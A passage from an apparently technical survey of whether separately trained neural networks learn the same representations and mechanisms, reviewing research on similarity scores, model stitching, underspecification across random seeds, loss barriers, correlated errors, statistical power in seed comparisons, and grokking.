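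Here $I(X; Z_2 \mid Z_1)$ is the information about $X$ that $Z_2$ adds when $Z_1$ is already known. They prove that two such representations are equally useful for every task whose right answer depends only on the input, because processing can't create information. If $Z_2$ adds nothing about the picture, it adds nothing about whether the picture shows a dog. By the same reasoning, two representations with the same information about which breed of dog a picture shows must have the same information about whether it shows a dog.

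Networks that perform equally well on a task don't necessarily discard the same information. For example, two networks can be equally good at telling dogs from cats even though one discards the background and the other discards the lighting.

The guarantee covers what the best possible final layers could do with the two representations. The networks' actual final layers may use different parts of the same information, so their answers can still differ.

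It also covers only the distribution of inputs on which the representations match, because these quantities are averages over that distribution. The two runs of the one-unit network meet the condition exactly, and any task about $x_1$ is equally easy with either run's hidden activation. But the input (0, 1) never occurs in that distribution, so it contributes nothing to the averages, and an input that occurs once in a million contributes almost nothing.

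### From matching outputs to matching representations

Under some conditions, equal outputs do imply equivalent representations. A result of this sort is about identifiability, which is the question of how much of a network's inside its outputs determine. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider networks that turn each input $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$ and have another list $g(y)$ for each possible answer $y$. The probability of an answer is

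$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}},$$

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Many language models and image classifiers work this way.

If two such networks give every answer the same probability on every input, an invertible linear transformation turns one network's $f(x)$ into the other's. The theorem also requires the lists to use all the available dimensions. GPT-2 easily meets this requirement, since it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

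However, two networks can give nearly equal probabilities and still have very different representations. We can picture each answer as an arrow from the centre of a circle, with the inputs clustered around the arrow for their right answer. Putting the arrows in a different order, and moving the clusters with them, doesn't change which answer is most probable. It changes only the small probabilities of the wrong answers, which shrink as the arrows get longer. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The correlation between the two representations never rose above 0.001, even after the best linear transformation.

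They found something similar in networks trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. In one run, the representations of trucks lay between those of cars and ships, and in another between those of cars and horses. The two runs had almost the same loss on test pictures, 1.19 and 1.18, but their representations correlated at only 0.55. If an unfamiliar picture fell just outside the truck cluster, on the side away from the cars, the first network might classify it as a ship and the second as a horse. The case was artificial because they had limited the representations to two dimensions. The two networks' output probabilities also differed considerably, despite the similar losses.

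Nielsen and colleagues also defined a distance that compares the logarithms of the probabilities, which makes it sensitive to differences between very unlikely answers. If this distance between two networks is at most $\varepsilon$ and their representations have $M$ dimensions, then the representations differ by at most $2M\varepsilon$, on a scale where 0 is a match. This bound is loose. With 1,000 dimensions, it is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0005, and even with two dimensions, the photograph networks were too far apart for it to apply. Still, the result is a reason to compare the full lists of probabilities, including those for unlikely answers, and not just accuracy. In a simple classification task, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations.

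The theorem covers only the final representation. Two networks can agree on every possible input and still differ in their earlier layers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. On a website called Picbreeder, people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of mutated versions. Each picture came from a small network that takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour. One of these networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the skull, using the same architecture but starting from new random weights.

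The bred network and the trained network draw skulls that look identical. Each network takes only pixel positions as input, so the picture shows its entire behaviour. In the bred network, symmetrical patterns appear early and later units build on them. The trained network makes the skull from a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the symmetry appears only in the final layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while in the trained network it usually distorted the skull and broke the symmetry.

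Further training changes weights, so two networks that now agree on every input could respond very differently to the same extra training. A developer who plans to train a model further therefore has reason to care about its mechanism, even if it already behaves perfectly. But Kumar and colleagues compared human-guided breeding with ordinary training, so their example doesn't show that two ordinary runs would differ this much. They hypothesize that their findings extend to large models. Their evidence includes GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such inconsistencies are harder to find in newer models.

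### The disjunction problem

Philosophers of mind have long discussed a version of this difficulty. Suppose a certain state of your brain occurs whenever you see a dog, but a horse in poor light can cause it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "dog or horse in poor light", and you aren't mistaken when a horse causes it. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem because the content becomes a list of things joined by "or".

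*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies the problem to the evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis. Similarity scores can show that two networks organise a set of inputs alike, but not what the activations represent. If a unit is active for red circles and inactive for blue squares, its activity correlates perfectly with both redness and roundness, and so does the activity of a matching unit in another network. You can't tell from the correlation which property either unit represents.

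Landau and Keren connect this to the finding by Gröger and colleagues that wide networks get high scores by chance, but the two problems need different remedies. Shuffling the inputs exposes similarity that arises by chance. Such calibration can't remove the effect of the link between red and round, because that link is a real regularity in the training data. Only inputs that break the link, such as a blue circle, can reveal its effect.

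One philosophical answer is that content depends on function: a state represents dogs if it exists because responding to dogs was useful, through evolution or learning. Responding to a horse is then a mistake. Landau and Keren propose that researchers should likewise study what a network's activations do for it and how later parts of the network use them. This would help in many cases, but less with the red circles. Responding to redness and responding to roundness were equally useful in training, so the training history doesn't show which one the unit tracks. The later layers don't show this either, because they receive the same activation whichever property the unit tracks. To find out, a researcher has to separate the two properties by trying new inputs or by tracing how the earlier layers compute the activation.

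### Joining two networks together

Model stitching seems a more demanding test than a similarity score because it checks whether one network can use another's representations. A researcher joins the early layers of network A to the late layers of network B with a small extra layer, the stitch, and trains only the stitch. If the combined network is at least as accurate as B, the researcher counts the two networks as compatible at that layer.

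Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tried this on networks they knew to rely on different information. Their main data set was handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit. One network had learned to recognise the digits when the colours were random, and another the colours when the digits were random. They fed the output of the colour network's early layers into the digit network's late layers and trained the stitch on the main data set. At all five layers they tried, the combination was more accurate than the digit network alone.

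They then joined a network trained on plain coloured patches, with no digits, to one trained on grey digits, and trained the stitch to send each colour to a digit's class. The combination scored 100%, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task. Smith and colleagues also made clusters of random noise, one for each class, and stitched them into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. From the third block of layers onwards, the combination classified at least 96% of the noise correctly, while the network's accuracy on real photographs was 76%.

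They argue that stitching requires only well-separated clusters, which the stitch can move to the positions network B uses. When they made the clusters overlap more, accuracy fell. Stitching can therefore show that both networks separate the classes on the inputs used, but not that they do so using the same property.

Almudévar and Ortega argue that a proper test needs a stitch in each direction, since a successful stitch from A to B shows only that A's representation contains the information B needs. That requirement is sensible, but it doesn't solve the problem here, because Smith and colleagues also stitched the digit network into the colour network, and that worked at some layers too. When every digit has its own colour, colour and shape carry the same information about the right answer, so the two networks are equivalent for that task on that data.

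More encouragingly, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that if two networks have similar tables of pairwise similarities, stitching the networks together can cause only limited error. This result again concerns an average over a distribution of inputs, so it doesn't extend to inputs outside that distribution.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the failure to a different omission. Ordinary stitching ignores a network's invariances, which are the changes to an input that do not alter the network's representation of it. The digit network's representation is unaffected by a change of background, for example, and the colour network's by a change of digit. The paper's revised method checks compatibility both forwards and backwards, and can tell such networks apart. It also greatly reduces a related fault, where the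 stitch itself picks up a useful pattern that neither network had learned. Invariances are closer to what a developer needs to know, because they concern how a network responds when the input changes.

### Similarity scores as predictors

The examples so far show that networks can match on familiar inputs but differ on new ones. To find out how often this happens in ordinary networks, researchers have checked whether networks with similar representations also perform similarly on unfamiliar inputs.

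Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, set the pattern for these tests. They argued that a good measure should react to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. CKA did badly at detecting the changes that matter. The researchers deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with those along which activations varied least. They had to delete 97% of the directions before CKA registered a bigger difference than it did between two intact copies of the network trained from different seeds. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the layer to judge whether film reviews were positive had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

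Ding and colleagues also tested whether measures of similarity between networks on familiar inputs predicted differences in their accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The measures sometimes did, but on one set of models none did better than chance.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), Cui, Kumar and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, a setup that closely fits the argument from convergence. They tested the networks on pictures with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blurring or reduced contrast. For each network, they used CKA to measure how far its representations of normal pictures were from those of the most accurate network, and they also measured the difference in accuracy between the two on the corrupted pictures. The rank correlation between these distances was 0.139, where 1 would mean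 that CKA ranked the networks in exactly the same order as the accuracy differences did, and 0 that it was no help in predicting that order.

Part of the problem was that pictures that look alike tend to have similar activations in any network. The first layers of two networks with weights scrambled by random noise had a CKA of 0.99. Cui and colleagues developed a correction for the similarity between the pictures themselves, which lowered this score to 0.43. But the correction raised CKA's correlation with accuracy on corrupted pictures to only 0.145.

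That is weak evidence that networks with similar representations behave similarly on new inputs, but it isn't strong evidence against this. The 50 networks were almost equally accurate on normal pictures, so there may have been little variation to predict. Equally accurate networks can also disagree about individual pictures. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of the field, found that few studies had examined how similar representations relate to similar behaviour. It also describes an experiment in which researchers gave networks almost any CKA score they chose while barely changing the networks' behaviour.

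A score based on circuits did much better in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used 48 image classifiers, one for each combination of four architectures, four training methods and three ways of discouraging overfitting. The PACS data set has seven classes of object in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). They trained each classifier on three styles and tested it on the fourth.

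For each class and style, they extracted the circuit that the classifier used. Their circuit alignment score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. A classifier scores well if it recognises a dog in much the same way in a photograph and a painting, and recognises a guitar in some other way. The researchers compared this score with three others by how well each ranked the classifiers' accuracy on the unfamiliar style:

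| Score | Rank correlation with accuracy on the unfamiliar style |
|---|---|
| Circuit alignment score | 0.88 |
| CKA | 0.58 |
| SVCCA, which compares the main directions of variation | 0.23 |
| Representational similarity analysis, which compares tables of distances | 0.14 |

On two larger data sets, the correlations for the circuit score were 0.82 and 0.79. This is good evidence that how a network computes its answers on familiar inputs can help predict how well it will do on unfamiliar ones.

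It isn't a direct test of convergence, though, because the circuit score compares one network with itself across styles, whereas the argument from convergence compares two networks, or one network at two times. The 48 classifiers also differed in architecture and training method, so the differences between them were much larger than those between seeds. And Banerjee and colleagues computed CKA and the other two scores from numerical summaries of the circuits, not from the activations as is usual, so the scores' usual performance could be better or worse than the table shows. A much simpler predictor, accuracy on held-back pictures in the familiar styles, had a correlation of 0.73, higher than any of those three scores.

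Banerjee and colleagues assumed a link between circuit alignment and accuracy and tested it by experiment. They proved it only for a classifier with perfect accuracy on every style. The score also depended on variety in the familiar inputs. When they calculated it from a single style, the correlation fell to between about 0.39 and 0.52, because one style isn't enough to tell which circuits survive a change of style.

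## Testing separately trained networks on unfamiliar inputs

The most direct test of the fourth step is to train the same network several times, changing only the random seed, and give every copy inputs unlike the training data. If the copies still agree, a change of mechanism is less likely to be arbitrary. Researchers have compared the activations and answers of such copies. The copies are nearly unanimous on some tests, but their accuracy differs by more than 60 percentage points on others.

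### Agreement inside the networks

CKA gives one score for a whole collection of inputs, which can hide a minority that two networks represent quite differently. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, scored each input separately. The score for input $i$ compares row $i$ of the two similarity tables that CKA uses, $K$ for network A and $L$ for network B:

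$$s_i=\frac{\sum_j K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_j K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j L_{ij}^2}}.$$

In one study, researchers trained pairs of image classifiers on small photographs. The networks in each pair differed only in their starting weights. Such networks usually have a CKA (a measure of how similar their internal representations are) above 0.9 near the output, but about 710 of the 10,000 test pictures scored below 0.85. The two networks disagreed most about those pictures and misclassified most of them.

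Kolling and colleagues then altered a tenth of the test pictures in several ways, and the altered pictures scored lower than the untouched ones for every kind of alteration. This is less surprising for one kind, which they had designed to fool one of the two networks. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) used CKA and also found that pairs of small networks generally represented familiar kinds of input more similarly than unfamiliar ones. These results suggest that internal agreement between small networks tends to weaken as inputs become less familiar.

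### High similarity can mean shared ignorance

Some similarity scores rise on unfamiliar inputs. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models that take in molecules, materials or proteins, including a few general language models that received molecules as text. Most of the models that use atomic positions had trained on the same large collection of materials, so the study used those materials as familiar inputs and a collection of larger molecules as unfamiliar ones.

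On the familiar materials, the models that predicted energies well represented largely the same structures as neighbours, while the weaker models differed from them and from each other. On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models did badly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. The representations matched less in their close neighbours than on the materials, but more in their overall arrangement.

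Two representations can get a high similarity score even if both contain very little information, because the score measures only how much of their content is the same. Suppose that two networks represent only the number of atoms in a molecule. They will arrange any set of molecules identically and get a perfect similarity score, though neither can distinguish a medicine from a poison with the same number of atoms. Edamadaka and colleagues could recognise the collapse only because they also knew that the models' predictions were poor.

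If every run ignores the same distinctions, and the final layers also treat the inputs alike, a reorganised network will probably ignore those distinctions too. This makes the network more predictable, but it doesn't help a developer who needs the network to make those distinctions. Edamadaka and colleagues also found that models with the same training data resembled each other most on familiar inputs, while models with the same architecture resembled each other most on unfamiliar ones. That would support the idea that runs of one architecture converge on unfamiliar inputs, but they compared finished models of many designs, not runs that differed only in their seeds.

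Networks can also be insensitive to different changes in their inputs. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from noise and adjusted it until a network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a natural picture or sound. When they matched a late layer, the resulting input, called a metamer, was often unrecognisable to people and to other networks. Each network was therefore insensitive to some differences that affected the others. Nobody will meet such inputs by accident, so metamers show that these differences in sensitivity exist but not how often they matter.

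Language models seem to offer better news for convergence. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, looked for a linear formula that converts one model's final activations into another's. They trained a classifier on the second model's activations and then gave it converted activations from the first. When they fitted the formula on text from the task itself, the classifier did nearly as well as before. They then fitted it only on unrelated text, namely Wikipedia articles and film reviews:

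| Task | Chance | Formula fitted on unrelated text | Second model's own activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 17% | 58–66% | 95–97% |
| Topic of a news story | 25% | 71–86% | 92–93% |
| Category of an encyclopedia entry | 7% | 54–80% | 99% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 33% | 45–64% | 62–78% |

The formula still beat chance everywhere, though it usually lost a good deal of accuracy. However, the text was new only to the task, since both models had almost certainly been trained on many encyclopedia articles and reviews. The result therefore shows that their correspondence extends from one kind of ordinary text to another, but not what happens on inputs that are unfamiliar to the models themselves.

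Gorbett and Jana also tried the formula at different depths in two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. At the last layer, the combined model answered 70% of a set of exam questions correctly in one direction and 58% in the other. It answered none correctly when the formula was applied a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. They conclude that the models share a way of arranging outputs, and that this isn't evidence of shared reasoning. But the zeros are weak evidence that the reasoning differs, because the researchers apparently sent the converted activations straight to the second model's output stage, which would probably struggle even with that model's own middle layers.

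### Equal scores and different answers

The best-known disagreement in behaviour concerns word order. BERT is a language model that learned general English from a large collection of text. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of it further to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier.

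A model can do well at this task by answering "yes" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. This shortcut fails on "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse". McCoy and colleagues tested every copy on ordinary held-back pairs and on HANS, a collection of pairs that reveals reliance on this shortcut and two related ones. Guessing would score 50% on HANS.

| Test | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Average |
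|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-back pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Same words, shortcut gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| Same words, shortcut gives the wrong answer | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Second sentence is a run of words from the first, but doesn't follow | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| Second sentence is a complete clause or phrase from the first, but doesn't follow | 3% | 24% | 13% |

Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs that only swapped subject and object. The ordinary test could not show which copies almost always followed the shortcut and which took some account of word order.

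This result is closely relevant to mechanism swaps because every copy began from the same trained network. The copies were then trained further on identical data and learned different rules, although little more than the order of the examples differed between them. McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if BERT's original training also differed between copies.

In earlier work, McCoy and other colleagues trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on artificial data that fitted two rules equally well. Some types consistently learned the same rule, while others learned different rules in different runs. Whether the random seed affects which rule a network learns can therefore depend on the architecture as well as the data.

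D'Amour and colleagues generalised the problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other inputs. They distinguish it from a fault that the data cause in every run. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that worry them, so any model that does as well as possible on such pictures has to use the marks. Every run would share that fault, so comparing seeds would not reveal it.

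For photographs, they trained a standard network, ResNet-50, fifty times. They also trained a larger network, BiT, thirty times, starting each run from the same partly trained model. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations between runs, in percentage points.

| | Ordinary photographs | Pixelated photographs | ObjectNet |
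|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, accuracy | 75.9% (0.1) | 19.7% (2.4) | 25.9% (0.2) |
| BiT, accuracy | 86.2% (0.1) | 55.5% (0.8) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| ResNet-50, images on which two runs disagree | 16.0% | not given | 50.9% |
| BiT, images on which two runs disagree | 6.4% | not given | 25.3% |

The spread in ResNet-50's accuracy across runs was more than twenty times larger on pixelated photographs than on ordinary ones, which is the clearest evidence of underspecification. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also did little to predict which runs would be most accurate on pixelated ones.

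Disagreement between two ResNet-50 runs grew roughly in step with their errors. The runs disagreed three times as often on ObjectNet as on ordinary photographs, but each was also wrong three times as often. Disagreement was 66% of the error rate on ordinary photographs and 69% on ObjectNet. Even so, runs whose accuracy on ObjectNet differed by only a fraction of a point gave different answers to half the images.

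D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in networks meant for practical use. Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease varied more on pictures from a type of camera they had not seen in training. Two of the copies had nearly the same relationship between confidence and accuracy on four familiar cameras, but not on the new one. The researchers also trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version twenty times. When these models judged how similar two sentences were, the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending partly on the random seed of the original training.

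Runs can also fall into two separate groups. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to judge whether two objects in a picture were the same. Their best network had already learned from pictures and captions, and they trained it further on pairs of squiggles. Its median accuracy was 99.6% on new squiggles and at least 96.7% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects.

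Those medians came from five runs. Four got nearly everything right on the unfamiliar pictures, and one did much worse. Runs of another type of network, trained on handwritten characters, split three to two. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples. Only the two set-ups that generalised best showed the split across all three unfamiliar collections, so good typical performance does not rule out a bad run.

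These experiments used models that are now outdated. The largest BERT had 340 million weights, and current language models have no difficulty with the examples about nurses and pilots. In 2025, Van der Wal and colleagues repeated the training of small language models but tested them on ordinary questions. In 2026, Gorbett and Jana compared large models from different developers. Neither study trained a large language model many times and tested the resulting models on inputs where rival rules give different answers. The older results therefore show that training runs can differ in this way, and how to detect it, but not how often this happens with today's largest models.

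### Separate regions of low loss

The geometry of the loss offers one explanation for why runs fall into groups. Imagine every possible setting of the weights as a place on a map, with the loss as its height. Training moves downhill, and two runs may end in the same valley or in valleys with a ridge between them. To look for a ridge between networks $A$ and $B$, researchers blend their weights,

$$\theta_\alpha=\alpha\,\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_B,$$

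and measure the loss as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The height of the barrier is

$$\max_{\alpha}\;\bigl[L(\theta_\alpha)-\alpha L(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\bigr].$$

If it is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity.

Two networks can have a loss barrier between them and still use the same mechanism. For example, if a network outputs $\hat y = abx$ and the right answer is $x$, the weights $a=b=1$ and $a=b=-1$ both give the right answer for every input. Halfway between these settings, both weights are 0, so the output is 0, and for $x=1$ half the squared error is 0.5. This barrier exists only because flipping both signs leaves the output unchanged. Reordering the units of a larger network can create a barrier in the same way.

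The absence of a barrier doesn't guarantee the same mechanism either. In the network that sorted red circles and blue squares, input weights of (1, 0) sorted by shape and (0, 1) by colour. The weights in every blend of the two add up to 1 and fit the training data perfectly, so there is no barrier, but the two networks classify a blue circle differently. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether barriers correspond to differences in mechanism in real networks.

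Lubana and colleagues argue that a barrier implies different mechanisms if it remains after allowing for such symmetries. They trained some image classifiers on photographs with a small box whose position revealed the correct label, and others on the same photographs without the box. The straight line between the two kinds of network had a barrier, even after the researchers reordered the units to match. They easily found a curved path with low loss, but the networks' reliance on the box changed along it. Because these networks had different training data, the experiment can't show how often different seeds alone put runs in different valleys.

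In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of the random seed alone, using the BERT copies that McCoy and colleagues had trained. They took the five copies that did best on the misleading word-order pairs and the five that did worst. Copies from the same group generally had no barrier between them, while copies from different groups tended to have a high one. They found this using only ordinary sentence pairs, and they found similar groups among models that judged whether two questions meant the same thing.

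More training did not usually bring the groups together. In the question task, models near the edge of the smaller group sometimes drifted towards the larger one, but models near the centre of either group settled further into it. If large models behave the same way, further training on the same data would often leave an established rule in place, whether or not it is right. Models don't always end up in separate valleys. Juneja and colleagues note that earlier work on image classifiers found that copies with the same trained starting point all ended up in one valley.

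The BERT copies also differed internally on familiar sentences. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) compared the ten best and ten worst copies by joining the early layers of one to the late layers of another. When more than about three-quarters of the layers came from the first copy, accuracy fell considerably if the two copies were from different groups, but barely fell if they were from the same group. CKA also separated the two groups in the late layers, but not in the early ones.

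This is encouraging for internal comparisons, because a difference that mattered on unfamiliar sentences was visible on familiar ones. Smith and colleagues got misleading results from stitching when they trained an extra layer to translate between two networks. Brown and colleagues didn't need such a layer, because all the copies started from the same BERT. But they knew in advance which copies belonged to which group and did not test whether the comparison could have found the groups without that knowledge.

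### Evidence that runs agree

In several of these studies, the networks agreed as much as they disagreed. All 100 BERT copies classified the same 6,526 of 9,815 ordinary sentence pairs correctly and the same 526 incorrectly. On HANS, the copies' results were fairly consistent in five of the six broad categories. In two of those five, the copies were consistently wrong, as one would expect if nearly all of them had learned the same shortcuts.

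The ObjectNet results also imply a good deal of agreement. Two ResNet-50 runs gave the same answer on 49% of the images. Each was right on at most about 26%, so they must have given the same wrong answer on at least about 23%. That is far more than chance would produce, given how many wrong labels there were to choose from.

Natural changes in the data often make little difference to the spread in performance between runs. WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, includes tissue slides from new hospitals and wildlife photographs from new cameras. Across its data sets, the standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6 percentage points off-distribution and 2.0 in distribution. This offers some reassurance to developers who care about overall accuracy, but it is little evidence about mechanisms, because on ObjectNet runs can match in accuracy and still disagree on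 half the images.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answers. For many changes of data, accuracy on unfamiliar inputs rises in a straight line with accuracy on familiar ones, once both are on a suitable scale. In those cases, the paper found that agreement between networks follows nearly the same line. A researcher can then estimate agreement on unfamiliar inputs from agreement on familiar ones.

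That regularity is evidence against the idea that networks disagree unpredictably as soon as inputs become unfamiliar. But it holds even for networks with different architectures, so it doesn't require a shared circuit. It also predicts only how much networks agree, not which inputs they agree on. Two networks could agree on 90% of a collection of inputs and differ on every input of the one kind a developer cares about.

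Adversarial images provide more specific evidence. These are pictures with tiny changes designed to make a network give a wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that images made to fool one network often fooled another, even one trained on a different part of the data, so the networks must have had some weakness in common.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced much of this to the data. They added to each training picture a faint pattern that one network associated with a different class, then labelled the picture as that class, so every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these pictures still did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The faint patterns were therefore real regularities in the original photographs that separate networks had learned to use, which is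 evidence that shared data causes networks to learn shared features.

Large language models make many of the same mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options, models picking wrong answers at random would agree 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

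Models can make the same mistakes without reasoning the same way. They may have been trained on the same false claim, or one wrong option may be especially plausible. Sometimes the answer key is incorrect, as McCoy and colleagues suspected for some of the pairs that all their copies got "wrong". The test questions were also fairly ordinary, so the results are better evidence about familiar inputs than unfamiliar ones.

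Li, Vu and colleagues tried to separate the influence of the data from that of the task, and found that sharing either increased similarity, at least in small networks. When they trained pairs of networks with more training examples in common, the two generally became more similar, on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. In another experiment, all the networks saw the same pictures, each containing a coloured shape and a digit. A network that named only the shape and one that named only the digit were less similar than two networks that both named the shape, the digit and the colour.

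Agreement that comes from shared data still counts as evidence for the argument from convergence, because a network that reorganises itself midway through training keeps the same data and task. Such agreement is a weaker guide to the effects of further training on new data or for a new objective.

### How many runs, and which inputs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether runs of a model settle on the same rule. Five seeds are common in published work, but a handful of agreeing runs excludes much less than it seems to. If a share $q$ of all runs learns a different rule, the chance that $n$ runs include at least one of them is

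$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

| Number of runs | Chance of seeing a rule that 20% of runs learn | If all the runs agree, largest share that could still differ (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% |
| 10 | 89% | 26% |
| 20 | 99% | 14% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 6% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 3% |

Ten runs are a reasonable minimum for detecting a common alternative, but a 95% chance of detecting one that occurs in 5% of runs requires about sixty. Few developers can train a large model from scratch that many times. They can instead run the test on smaller models, or take a partly trained model and continue training it several times with the data in different orders. Continuing from a partly trained model also comes closer to addressing the real concern, which is what that particular model may turn into.

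The choice of test inputs, or probes, matters as much as the number of runs. The rival rules should give different answers on them, as they would for blue circles or sentences with subject and object swapped. HANS also includes pairs on which the shortcut is right, so a model can't score well by always answering "no". D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing models on separate groups within the data, on data from a different source, and on pairs of inputs that differ in a single respect. For a language model, such a pair might be two versions of a request that differ only in whether the user seems to know the right answer.

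Each kind of probe needs enough examples to distinguish real differences from luck. If runs get a fraction $p$ of $n$ examples right and differ only by luck, the standard deviation between them will be at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p=0.5$, the standard error is 5 percentage points for 100 examples and 1.6 for 1,000. The 17-point spread that McCoy and colleagues found for swapped subjects and objects would be far too large to be luck even if the test had only 100 pairs.

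A small spread in error rates can overstate how much training runs really differ. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of further training for each of two sizes of BERT, which were trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller model's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated real difference between runs was only 0.21. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real.

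More examples can't make up for too few runs. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, studied comparisons of two training methods in medical imaging with one run of each. If $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations between seeds, the uncertainty in the difference is

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}^2+\delta_A^2+\delta_B^2},$$

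where SE is the uncertainty from the limited number of test cases. Only SE shrinks as the test grows. With a seed variation of 1 point for each method, the total never falls below 1.4 points, and in their simulations a difference had to exceed about 3 points before they could be confident in it. A developer who changes a training recipe and sees honesty scores fall by 2 points after a single run therefore can't tell whether the recipe was responsible.

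Finally, a developer should look at every run and every kind of probe separately. Suppose four runs score 98% on a probe and the fifth scores 60%. The median is 98%, which gives no sign of the fifth run's low score, and the mean is about 90%, which isn't close to any run's score. Averaging over kinds of probe can also hide differences between runs. In the last category of the HANS table, the copies' scores ranged only from 3% to 24%, but on one of its five kinds of sentence they ranged from 14% to 70%. Plotting one point for each run on each kind of probe makes these differences visible, and comparing the runs' answers example by example can reveal disagreements between runs with equal scores.

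## Following one network through its reorganisations

The argument from convergence is about how one network changes during training, so comparing separate runs, which start from random weights, gives only indirect evidence. Researchers can observe the change directly by saving copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and running the same tests on each copy. In some networks the changes are orderly: circuits form at similar points in training, or new parts take over an old algorithm. In others, the answers to unfamiliar inputs reverse while scores on familiar inputs stay the same.

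### From memorising to a general rule

Grokking is the best-known case of one mechanism replacing another. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all possible division problems modulo 97. It solved nearly all of these within 1,000 training steps, but showed very little sign of solving the other half until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to solve almost all of them.

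A memorised list of answers and a general rule both fit the training problems, so replacing one with the other is a mechanism swap. Unlike the swap from shape to colour, this one shows up on held-back examples, because a memorised list has no answers for them.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, followed the change inside networks that add on a clock with 113 hours. The finished network used the clock method, with five hands turning at different speeds. The researchers measured the loss at earlier checkpoints, first keeping only the parts of the computation at those five speeds, then removing only those parts. By both measures, the clock circuit grew steadily before the network could solve new problems. The network first memorised the training problems, then built the circuit while keeping the memorised answers, and finally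 lost those answers through weight decay. Accuracy on new problems jumped only in that last phase. Networks trained from five different seeds all showed this delayed jump, known as grokking.

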